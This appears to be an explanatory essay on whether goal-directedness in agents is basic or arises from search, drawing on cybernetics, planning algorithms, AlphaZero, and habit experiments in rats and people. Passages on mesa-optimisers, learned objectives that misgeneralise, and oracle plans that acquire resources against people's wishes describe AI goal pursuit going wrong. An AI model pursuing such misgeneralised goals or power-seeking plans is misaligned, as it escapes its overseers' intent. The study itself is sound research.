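# Is Goal-Directedness a Basic Property of Agents or a Product of Search?

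## What the question asks

Something is goal-directed if it acts in ways that tend to bring about a particular outcome. People describe animals, one another, guided missiles, and lately AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves as goal-directed. They disagree about what makes this description true. Some hold that an agent pursues an outcome because it cares about that outcome, and that caring is a lasting concern that exists before any particular piece of reasoning and directs that reasoning. Others hold that the agent searches over a model of the world, and that "caring" only describes what such a search tends to produce.

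An exchange on an internet forum about AI risk shows how the disagreement arises. The participants were discussing whether people could let an AI system propose plans and then veto some of them. One participant supposed that the system would not object to a veto. On this view, a program that has learned to play Tetris only searches for plans that correspond to good Tetris and does not want to play well. On the opposite view, it does want to play well. Another participant replied that both descriptions are acceptable and the choice between them is a matter of semantics, as long as anyone who compares the program with a human describes the human in the same way. If the program merely searches, then people too merely produce outputs that they expect to make a good plan for moving their bodies.

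The condition is sound, because a valid comparison must use the same vocabulary throughout. The remark about semantics is harder to accept. One Tetris program might try out placements for the falling block, predict the board each would leave, and score the results. Another might play just as well by reacting to the board with responses fixed during training. Agreeing on what "want" means would not determine which kind a given program is, because that depends on how the program works.

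### Four senses of having a goal

The sentence "this system has a goal" can make at least four different claims.

Calling a system goal-directed can mean that its behaviour converges on an outcome. A falcon in a grassy field heads towards its prey from wherever it starts, and adjusts its flight when the prey moves or an obstacle appears. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes the two marks that philosophers in this tradition look for. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. Both definitions leave open how the system works internally, as does Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

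The sentence can also mean that the system runs a search for the outcome. A chess program does this when it considers possible moves, works out what positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best score. This claim is about mechanism, so it can be true of a system that fails, such as a chess program that searches as thoroughly as a good one but loses because its scoring rule is bad. Not every search is the pursuit of a goal in the ordinary sense, either. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey of how AI safety researchers and others use the term, quotes Rohin Shah's view that an agent which searches over actions for the one that best achieves some measure of "goodness" is intuitively goal-directed. Shah makes an exception for an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A.

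Someone who calls a system goal-directed may instead mean that it cares about the outcome. For example, a person who wants to visit a sick friend finds the train line closed and asks a neighbour for a lift. Their concern for the friend existed before they made any plan, and it persists when a plan fails. The main dispute is whether this claim about caring adds anything to the claim about search. Those who think it does disagree about where the concern comes from. One view is that it comes from an organism's need to keep itself alive.

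Finally, the sentence can be about the past, meaning that something selected the system because it, or its ancestors, produced the outcome. Natural selection, for example, kept and copied hearts because they pumped blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of function on this idea, in which an item's function depends on its history rather than its present properties and dispositions. Roughly, an item can acquire a "proper function" by being a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed that function partly because of the properties that the copying preserved. On this account, a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its function.

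The four claims are largely independent. A thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature without considering any alternatives. The larva of a sponge has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a bundle of seven capacities that come in degrees, including goal-directedness and planning, and use the larva as an example of an agent with a low profile across them. They define goal-directedness as a capacity to have goals or a value function and to deploy internal resources towards them, which goes beyond the behavioural sense. As for history, the philosophers Tugby describes hold that a system could come about by accident and still be goal-directed, provided that its present organisation makes its behaviour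 plastic and persistent.

### Terms

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. "Brake whenever the light is red" is a very simple policy. Every agent has a policy in this sense, so saying that an agent has one implies nothing about the mechanism behind it. A lookup table, a reflex and a week of deliberation can all implement the same policy.

A world model is an internal structure that predicts what would follow from each possible action. A driver who knows that the bridge road floods after rain uses one to predict what would happen if she turned onto it tonight. The evaluator is the part of a system that scores predicted outcomes or plans. In a simple chess program, it may only add up the value of the pieces left on the board.

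Evaluators differ from utility functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A traveller might give 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving. An observer can write down a utility function for a system that contains nothing like it, whereas an evaluator is a working part of the system that someone could in principle find and damage. Shah draws a similar distinction in the *Literature Review*. Being able to model an agent as maximising expected utility does not show that the agent is goal-driven, but an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function probably is, most of the time.

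In run-time search, also called planning, an agent generates candidate actions or plans while acting, predicts their results, and selects among them by score. A navigation app does this when it compares several routes after the user types in an address. Training-time search selects the policy before the agent acts. The usual example in AI is gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. To train a network to recognise handwritten digits, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters in small steps that reduce its errors. Natural selection plays a comparable part for animals.

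The word "search" in the Tetris exchange could refer to either process. One participant pointed out that an agent in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a reward signal, starts with no information about the effects of its plans and has to discover them by trial and error. That search takes place during training, and the resulting policy may not search at all. The same participant contrasted this with board games, where a program can simulate the whole environment and so generate plans that nobody ever plays on a real board. Someone who says that a trained system "just searches" should therefore say when the search happens. If it all happened during training, the statement supports the claim about selection but does not prove the claim about run-time search.

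### Purpose as feedback

Philosophers and engineers argued over much of this before there were AI systems. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The three wanted to rescue the concept of purpose, which they thought scientists had discarded because the older idea of a final cause seemed to place a cause later in time than its effect.

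They studied an object from outside, through its outputs and how these relate to its inputs, and left its inner organisation to a different kind of study. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. They defined active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a roulette wheel does not. A clock does not meet it either, because its movement tends towards no final condition, even though the clock serves a purpose for its owner.

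The torpedo works by negative feedback. The gap between its position and the target's controls its steering, so each deviation produces its own correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this type. They also noticed that a machine built to hit a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard, overshoot further and miss altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They placed predictive behaviour at a higher level, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

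"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not make clear how far purpose is meant to be a fact about the object. The phrase "may be interpreted" suggests that an observer supplies the purpose, and the paper concedes that its definition is vague. Yet it also calls the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, arguing that a person who reaches for a glass selects the purpose and the muscles follow. That argument relies on the person's internal workings, which the paper had set aside.

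The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that if behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. Malapi-Nelson (2015) recounts a more damaging case in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, in which a rope ties a torpedo's nose to a ship. The ship pulls the torpedo along, the rope corrects any drift, and the torpedo eventually reaches the hull. By the feedback criterion, this torpedo seems to have as much purpose as one that steers itself.

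The 1943 essay did contain an answer to the towed-torpedo objection. The torpedo's energy comes from the ship, so its behaviour is passive, and the essay's scheme applies purpose only to active behaviour. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this answer in their 1950 reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, which revised the classification to include passive purposeful behaviour. Their examples, as given in Nahas (2025), *Organisms as Agents*, were the movement of a compass and a weighted roulette. If a compass needle counts as purposeful, it is hard to see why the towed torpedo does not. Malapi-Nelson reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener also dismissed some of Taylor's points as merely verbal and accused Taylor of relying on an outdated, Newtonian idea of causation. The accusation may be fair, but it does not answer the objection.

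According to Nahas, Taylor also objected that a knight can look for the Holy Grail even though there is no Grail for the knight's movements to correlate with, and that a torpedo is better described as aimed at destroying the ship than at the ship itself. So the definition is too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. The natural way to distinguish the torpedo that steers from the one on a rope is to look at how each reaches the ship, which means giving up a purely external study.

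### A mouse at a fork

We can apply all four claims to the same small example. A mouse stands at a fork in a maze. The left arm gives cheese with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The right arm gives cheese with probability 0.3 and otherwise water. The mouse has been in the maze many times and now nearly always goes left. An onlooker would probably say it wants the cheese.

The choice alone is weak evidence even for the claim about behaviour. Going left fits a mouse whose behaviour converges on cheese, but also one that avoids water or always turns left. Tugby discusses a similar difficulty with a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat could be out to catch a mouse or a bird. To test what the mouse would do under other conditions, an experimenter can swap the contents of the two arms, block the usual path or start the mouse from another corner,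 and see whether it still ends up at the cheese. Tugby doubts that statements about what an animal would do under other conditions can completely define having a goal, because the obvious versions either face counterexamples or become empty. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define fragility and other dispositions this way. Tugby considers the possibility that goal-directedness is likewise a real property of some systems that no description of behaviour can replace, which would make it basic in one clear sense. Even without a complete definition, varying the conditions works well enough as a practical test.

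Evidence for run-time search has to show that the mouse consults a prediction before it turns. Researchers can test for this by changing how much an outcome is worth to the mouse. If a mouse that has never been thirsty in the maze arrives thirsty and goes right on its first choice, a prediction of water at the end of the right arm explains the choice better than a stored habit of turning left. In a trained network, researchers can also look for internal activity that represents candidate actions, their predicted results and the scores, then alter that activity to see whether the choice changes. The second step is necessary because a network may carry a prediction that plays no part in what it does.

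Testing the claim about selection requires a different kind of record, and the mouse has two relevant histories. Natural selection acted on its ancestors and may have favoured an appetite for rich food. Learning in this particular maze then strengthened the turn to the left. Neither history shows how the mouse chooses today, because the same past rewards could have produced a habit or a planner. For a machine, the record also includes the designer's intentions, which can mislead too. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, even though its designer intended otherwise.

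Caring is the hardest of the four to test. A concern that exists before any search should affect behavior even when there is no fork, as when a hungry mouse sets off to explore an unfamiliar box, and it should stay aimed at the same goal when the maze and the available routes change. Someone who believes only in search can accept both predictions, because the evaluator also exists before the mouse reaches the fork and stays the same from one maze to the next. If caring just means having a lasting evaluator, the two sides differ mainly in vocabulary, as the forum reply suggested. If it means something more, such as whatever decides when a search begins or why the evaluator scores cheese as highly as it does, its proponents need to say what observation would reveal the difference.

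## How a search over a world model produces goal-directed behaviour

People who favour the search view think that one fairly simple algorithm accounts for what looks like wanting. An agent that uses it goes round the same loop for as long as it is acting:

1. It proposes some actions, or some longer plans.
2. Its world model predicts what each could lead to, and how likely each outcome is.
3. Its evaluator scores the outcomes.
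4. It selects the action or plan with the best score.
5. It carries out that action, or the first step of that plan.
6. It observes what happened and starts again from the new situation.

Steps 1 to 4 are the search and can run without affecting the world. Steps 5 and 6 turn the search into behaviour and let a planner adjust to unexpected events. If a delivery robot finds a door locked, its next predictions start from a state in which the door is locked, and plans that go through that door now score badly.

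An action can have several possible outcomes, so a planner needs a way to turn several scores into one. The standard method is to take an average weighted by probability, known as the expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that the world model assigns to outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the evaluator's score for that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total. In a planner, P and U correspond to working parts, and changing either one can change what the system does.

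### The mouse's calculation

Suppose the mouse at the fork works this way, and its evaluator gives 10 to cheese, 4 to water and 0 to nothing. With the same odds as before, the two arms score:

Left: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Right: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

The mouse goes left. The experimenter then lets it eat more than enough cheese somewhere else, and the mouse's evaluator now assigns cheese a value of 0.

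Left: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Right: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

The mouse goes right at the first opportunity. Its evaluator has changed but its world model has not, so it still expects to find cheese on the left four times out of five. The mouse switches to the right arm when the value of cheese falls below 5.6, where the two arms score the same. A mouse that had only stored a high value for turning left would keep turning left until it got there and found that it no longer liked the cheese.

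A change in the world model can also change the choice. If the mouse watches the experimenter swap the contents of the arms, left scores 5.8 and right scores 8, although the value of cheese hasn't changed. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the switch from left to right which part of the planner changed. To find out, the experimenter has to change one part and hold the other fixed.

### How large searches become feasible

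Two arms require only two predictions, but most problems have far too many possible plans to check. If every chess position offered thirty legal moves, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, would mean examining 729 million sequences. Chess programs therefore stop well short of the end of the game and estimate how good the position is at that point. In a problem without an opponent, the value of a situation s when the agent looks d steps ahead is

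V_d(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{d−1}(s′)

where s′ is a situation that might come next. At d = 0 the planner stops predicting and uses its estimate. In chess the program also assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for it. Checkmate usually lies beyond the depth limit, so for most of the game the program works towards positions that its estimate rates highly.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the chess program Stockfish chose its moves at the time. It estimated the value of a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Because such an estimate is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, the program first played out any captures and checks. It saved time with alpha-beta pruning, which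 abandons a line once it is certain not to affect the choice. If one reply by the opponent already makes a move worse than some other move, the program can skip the opponent's remaining replies. Stockfish also used rules of thumb to search promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones.

The paper's own program, AlphaZero, used Monte Carlo tree search instead. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and a number v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs many simulations (800 during training). Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that those simulations seldom tried. At the end of the line, the network estimates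 v, and the program includes it in the average for each move in that line. In a match, the program plays the move that the simulations chose most often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that one of the network's two outputs controls the breadth of the search tree and the other controls its depth.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's network, which focuses the search on the most promising lines. They also suggest that averaging position estimates helps AlphaZero because the errors tend to cancel out, whereas Stockfish's alpha-beta search can pass a single large error up to the final choice. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network for evaluating positions.

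The search also trains the network. Gradient descent adjusts v towards the actual result of each game, and adjusts the move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The network learns to predict the search's output without running the search. Some of what AlphaZero first worked out by run-time search therefore becomes a stored response, and a strong move depends partly on stored responses and partly on new search.

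Another way to save effort is to predict less. LeCun and Manyika (2026) give the example of neural networks that predict the behaviour of a fluid at a coarse scale, because an engineer may only need to know lift and drag. The mouse's model is even coarser. It includes what lies at the end of each arm but not the steps the mouse takes to get there.

### Search as the definition of an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a much-discussed AI safety paper, makes search the test of whether a system pursues anything. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The evaluator computes this objective function. Whether something is an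 optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but is not an optimiser, whereas the person who designed it was one, because they searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in.

Under this definition, training is a form of optimisation, since gradient descent searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. Most of the networks it produces, such as image classifiers, need not be optimisers themselves. If a trained network is an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and call the goal of its search the mesa-objective.

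They offer a simple model of when training would favour such a network. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the range of policies still in the running. Training can supply P bits in total, and the agent will face N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Suppose training spends f(x) bits on making a network that can do x bits of searching for itself. It divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation gets

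(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Nothing divides the final x, because a network that searches while acting can devote the whole search to the situation in front of it. To take some invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a network capable of 20 bits of search cost 200. With five situations, training without search provides 200 bits for each, and training a searcher provides only 180. With ten situations they tie at 100. With a hundred, it is 10 bits against 28, and the searcher is far ahead. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. It does explain why a fixed response might be enough for a mouse that only ever visits one fork, while an animal that keeps meeting new places would benefit from planning.

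The definition is imprecise. It is unclear whether people meet it, because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. The forum post *Searching for Search* argues that "search" is also imprecise, because the class of possible search algorithms is much larger and more flexible than the clear examples suggest. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, though they say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

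### Search with a replaceable target

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tries to say what kind of search matters in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He points out that people usually plan by narrowing down their options, rather than by producing lots of complete plans and throwing away the bad ones, which is how many people imagine search. Someone arranging a trip to the grocery store, for example, looks for a gap in their calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time. This rules out most possible plans without considering them individually. Similarly, standard route-finding algorithms get from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, rather than by generating complete routes and comparing them.

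Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output. It takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that someone can replace the goal without changing the rest of the machinery. Setting the value of cheese to 0 was a small-scale example of retargeting.

Wentworth argues that one search can serve many goals because heuristics depend mostly on the environment rather than the goal. For example, if someone has little free time, it helps to check the calendar first whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the dentist. A planner can also generate new heuristics by temporarily ignoring some constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which passages to explore first in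 the actual maze.

Wentworth expects training to produce this kind of search for two reasons. The first, which Hubinger and colleagues also give, is that training tends to favour compact solutions. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for solving mazes, so training might produce the general method even if the network only ever sees one maze. The second is that a planner which divides problems into smaller ones has to solve many problems with different goals, and a single search that accepts any goal takes up less space than a separate search for each. Only examining trained networks can confirm this prediction, which also assumes that the training tasks are varied enough to make a general method worthwhile.

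The replaceable target is the part relevant to the dispute about caring. On the way to Seattle, a traveller aims for Sacramento for a while and then for somewhere further north, but nobody would say that the traveller cares about Sacramento. If the traveller cares about any of these places, it is Seattle, which stays the destination while the intermediate targets change.

### Selection and control

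The 2019 definition leaves out some systems that seem to pursue goals quite well. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use the word "optimisation" for two different things. Selection tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one. The rejected candidates do not matter, apart from the time spent on them. Simulated annealing, for example, repeatedly changes a candidate solution and checks whether the result is better. Control has only one path through the world, and every step affects what is possible afterwards. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot try a turn and then undo it.

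Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser covers only selection. A missile that tracked its target with a simple world model and calculated its course from a formula would not count, even though it used the model to reach the target. Plants would not count either. Demski regards them as complicated thermostats that achieve difficult things without any obvious internal target. A chess program does count, because it uses selection to carry out control. It cannot take back a move, but it can consider as many moves as time allows before choosing one. Demski calls this the best known way to build powerful controllers, but thinks that systems start to resemble agents before they use selection in this way.

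The mouse does both selection and control. It selects while it stands at the fork and compares the arms. Entering an arm is control, because it uses up that turn. The mouse's selection can only be as good as its model. If the experimenter has secretly swapped the arms, the mouse still calculates 8 for the left arm, which is now worth 5.8 on average, so it searches correctly but chooses the worse arm. The visits that taught it the probabilities were also control, because each one gave it information and also determined whether it got a meal. Researchers call this a bandit problem, and Demski uses it to show that a task can be a control task even when earlier choices don't affect what is available later.

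Demski treats the distinction between selection and control as provisional, and suggests that it may separate ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. A search algorithm has to choose which candidate to examine next, and it cannot recover the time each examination takes. AlphaZero's choice of which line to simulate is therefore a control problem within a selection process, which is itself within a control process.

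### Explaining behaviour without a further want

The case for the search view is that the algorithm seems to explain the mouse's behaviour without a separate "want". Suppose the experimenter closes the left arm with a door, and the mouse knows from another maze that a lever of this kind opens doors. Going left without pressing the lever gets it nothing and scores 0. Going right scores 5.8. Pressing the lever and then going left scores 8, so the mouse does that, even though it has never been rewarded with cheese for pressing a lever.

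An observer would say that the mouse wants the door open, and the search view can explain this without adding a desire for open doors. Pressing the lever scores well only because cheese follows. If cheese is worth 0, the plan to press the lever is worth 0 too, and the mouse ignores the lever and goes right. If the lever jams, the plan no longer leads to cheese, and the mouse again goes right. The same search produces the new method, the subgoal and the decision to give up on it. If we credited the mouse with a separate wish to press levers, we would have to add that the wish appears and disappears exactly when the calculation changes.

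Some writers call this pattern "wanting". *Resources for Chapter 3*, online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, uses "want" for systems that reliably steer towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. It leaves open whether these systems have feelings. Used this way, the word describes behaviour, and search is one mechanism that could produce that behaviour.

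### Plans that nobody carries out

Without steps 5 and 6 of the loop, the planner would still propose, predict, score and select, but it would then print the selected plan and stop. Nothing more would happen unless someone acted on the plan. This planner does not seem to want cheese, even though its search could be identical to that of a robot mouse that goes and gets some. If it does not want cheese, wanting must involve more than search.

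A defender of the search view can reply that the whole loop matters, including the action. But a completely paralysed person can still want a glass of water and plan in detail how to get it. A better reply is that the paralysed person is still thirsty after making the plan, so they think of another way and try to signal to a nurse, whereas nothing makes the printing planner start again. If somebody asked, it would also plan a route to water tomorrow as readily as it planned a route to cheese today. It lacks a lasting target and something to start another search when the target has not been reached. These are additions to the search, and a supporter of caring could fairly say that they are what the word meant.

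Separating the planner from the action is harder on difficult tasks. Nobody can print a complete plan for a chess game, because it would need an answer to every series of moves the opponent might make. The planner has to print one move and wait for the result, or print an instruction to run another planner. When a person makes each move on the board and types in the reply, the process again includes steps 5 and 6, which the person performs. The planner and the person together pursue a win, and the person supplies the persistence. An ordinary chess program that moves the pieces itself has only very limited persistence. It does nothing to stop somebody from sweeping the pieces onto the floor, because its world model contains only positions and legal moves.

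The proposal to let people veto an AI system's plans depends on how risky the printed plans themselves are. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the forum writer Raemon (2022) reconstructs a conversation with Wentworth about an "oracle" that only answers questions. A researcher asks it how to cure cancer and intends to reject any plan that looks harmful. In the reconstruction, Wentworth argues that this underestimates the problem, because most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, often in ways that people would object to. Wentworth locates the difficulty in finding a good plan among an enormous number of others, regardless of who carries it out.

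Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to Raemon that the argument has the same form if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a chess grandmaster", where it is plainly wrong. Ngo thinks it probably also fails for "solve the Riemann hypothesis". The argument therefore needs to explain which tasks are hard enough, or closely enough connected to the rest of the world, for it to apply. Neither side's case depends on whether the oracle wants anything, because a plan can be dangerous to follow even if the machine that produced it doesn't care about the result.

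### Where the evaluator comes from

Another objection to the search view is that a search also needs values, which predictions alone don't supply. The mouse's world model predicts that cheese is more likely to be on the left, but this is a reason to go left only if the mouse values cheese. If the value of cheese is set to 0, the same predictions lead the mouse to go the other way. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues more generally that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, and that no chain of pure logic can end in one. A machine that only reasoned would therefore never be goal-directed, however well it reasoned.

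The premise seems right, but a planner does more than reason. It also has an evaluator, which is as physical as the rest of it. The objection does succeed against the claim that search can produce a goal where none existed. Every search in this section had a way to score outcomes before it began.

A proponent of the search view can still explain where the evaluator came from, though the explanation varies from system to system. People designed the features in Stockfish's old evaluation, although they set some of the weights automatically. AlphaZero's designers supplied only the rules of the game, which fix what counts as a win, and the program learned how good other positions are by playing against itself. Its estimate v therefore came from a search that already had a target, the results of finished games. If a network became an optimiser through training, its objective would be whichever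 one happened to work during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, because both goals would have earned the maximum score in training.

Natural selection has done something similar to people. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that evolution gave humans a desire for hot meals that is distinct from the genetic success it served, and that people went on to invent birth control. Natural selection has no goals and no evaluator that scores predictions. Some organisms simply leave more descendants than others. An evaluator can therefore originate in a process without goals, which counts against the idea that every goal must derive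 from an earlier goal.

The organism's own searches do not produce its evaluator. The mouse valued cheese before it compared the arms of the maze, and that is enough for caring if caring only means having a lasting evaluator. AlphaZero suggests how caring could involve more than scoring the plans that come up. Its network gives some moves higher probabilities before the search has scored any of them, so what it learned from past games influences which plans it considers as well as which one it prefers.

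## Behaviour that looks goal-directed but runs on habit

If its search were switched off, AlphaZero could still play chess by choosing the move its network rated most probable. An opponent might not notice the change at first. People also do many things that once took thought and now take almost none. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of someone who has moved house and, while chatting to a friend on the way home from work, takes the turn to the old address. The turn looks like part of a plan to get home, but such a plan would have led to the new address.

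### Learning a value for each action

A model-free system chooses without consulting a world model. The usual kind stores a number for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest number. Afterwards it compares the reward it received with the stored number, and moves the number part of the way towards the reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Q(a) is the stored value of action a, and r is the reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes Q(a). The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error.

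Suppose the mouse has a learning rate of 0.1 and a stored value of 5 for turning left. The value rises to 5.5 if the mouse finds cheese, which is worth 10, and falls to 4.5 if it finds nothing. Cheese turns up four times out of five, so the value tends to climb until it reaches about 8. At 8, cheese is 2 better than expected and an empty arm is 8 worse, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. The value of turning right settles around 5.8 in the same way. The mouse ends up with the numbers the planner calculated, but it has never worked out a probability or predicted what it will find.

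Now the cheese becomes worthless. The planning mouse scores the left arm at 0 and the right arm at 2.8, so it turns right at once. The model-free mouse still has stored values of 8 and 5.8, so it turns left. Each visit now yields 0 and lowers the left arm's stored value by a tenth, to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83 and then 5.25. The mouse goes left four times before the right arm looks better. Even then it will sometimes go back, because its value for the right arm is also out of date.

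The mouse stored a value of 5.8 for the right arm, with 3 from cheese and 2.8 from water, but it kept only the total and so cannot subtract the 3 for cheese. Drummond and Niv emphasise that this limitation is built into the method. Similarly, someone who relies on stored values to drive home cannot use the news that a road is closed until they reach the barrier.

When a reward comes only after several actions, the system also counts the value of the situation it has reached. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the prediction error in this form:

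δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s and a are the current situation and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. If the mouse has to go down an empty corridor to reach the fork, entering the corridor brings no reward but leads to a left turn worth 8, so the value of entering it also rises towards 8. The mouse then hurries down the corridor as though it had the cheese in mind. The rule produces this apparent foresight by passing values back, one step at a time, from the reward to the actions that preceded it.

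### Making the food worthless

Long before anyone wrote down these rules, psychologists disagreed about what animals learn. Edward Thorndike thought that a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response without becoming part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which actions lead to which outcomes. Both theories predict that a rat will press a lever as long as the rat is hungry and the lever delivers food.

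Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and also received another type that did not depend on pressing. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters then used a drug that causes nausea to put some rats off the food they had worked for and the others off the free food. When they gave the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats pressed less if they had been put off the food they had worked for than if they had been put off the free food.

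Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and then received a food that disgusted it, so a stored value for pressing would have been the same in both groups. The natural explanation is that the rats knew which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike of it.

Christopher Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. Some rats earned 100 rewards by pressing the lever before the food lost its value, and others earned 500. Devaluation greatly reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewards and had little effect on those with 500. The standard interpretation is that enough practice turns a planned action into a habit.

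Brain damage can change whether rats are sensitive to devaluation. In experiments that Drummond and Niv describe, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, remained sensitive even after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, towards the front, were insensitive even after moderate training. This suggests that rats have two partly separate circuits for choosing actions, and that practice affects which one controls behaviour.

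The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is more certain of its estimate. Stored values need a lot of experience to become accurate, while a planner's errors accumulate with each step it looks ahead. Planning should therefore dominate early in learning and close to the reward. Drummond and Niv compare this with expert chess players, who rely on a general sense of good positions in the middle of a game and calculate exact sequences of moves near the end. They also report that rats choosing between two levers with different foods stay sensitive to devaluation for longer. The mouse has a similar choice, so it might keep planning for longer than a rat with one lever.

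### Does overtraining reliably produce habits?

Even in rats, longer training does not always reduce sensitivity to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive after 50 training sessions and again after at least 100, although individuals varied. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats pressed less for a devalued food after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, which suggests that insensitivity does not always result from long practice.

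The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to produce habits through extra training, two of them in attempts to repeat the snack experiment. In another, students had either six or 99 training trials in pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, the students with more training were no more likely to keep protecting it.

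Two later replications of the snack experiment also found no effect of training. Most participants in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, so the researchers suggested a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to take home. To test this, they had 107 people earn pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that gold would now cost them money.

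People who had trained for three days cut back on the devalued picture about as much as people who had trained for one day. A cluster analysis put 71 participants in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in a group that adjusted less. The strong group included 40 of the 52 people with longer training and 31 of the 55 with shorter training, which is hard to explain if one day had already produced strong habits. People who adjusted less also tended to dislike the devalued picture less. The correlation was modest (0.32), but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations when they reanalysed the data from the two replications. Some of the apparently habitual responses were probably directed at goals that the experimenters had failed to remove.

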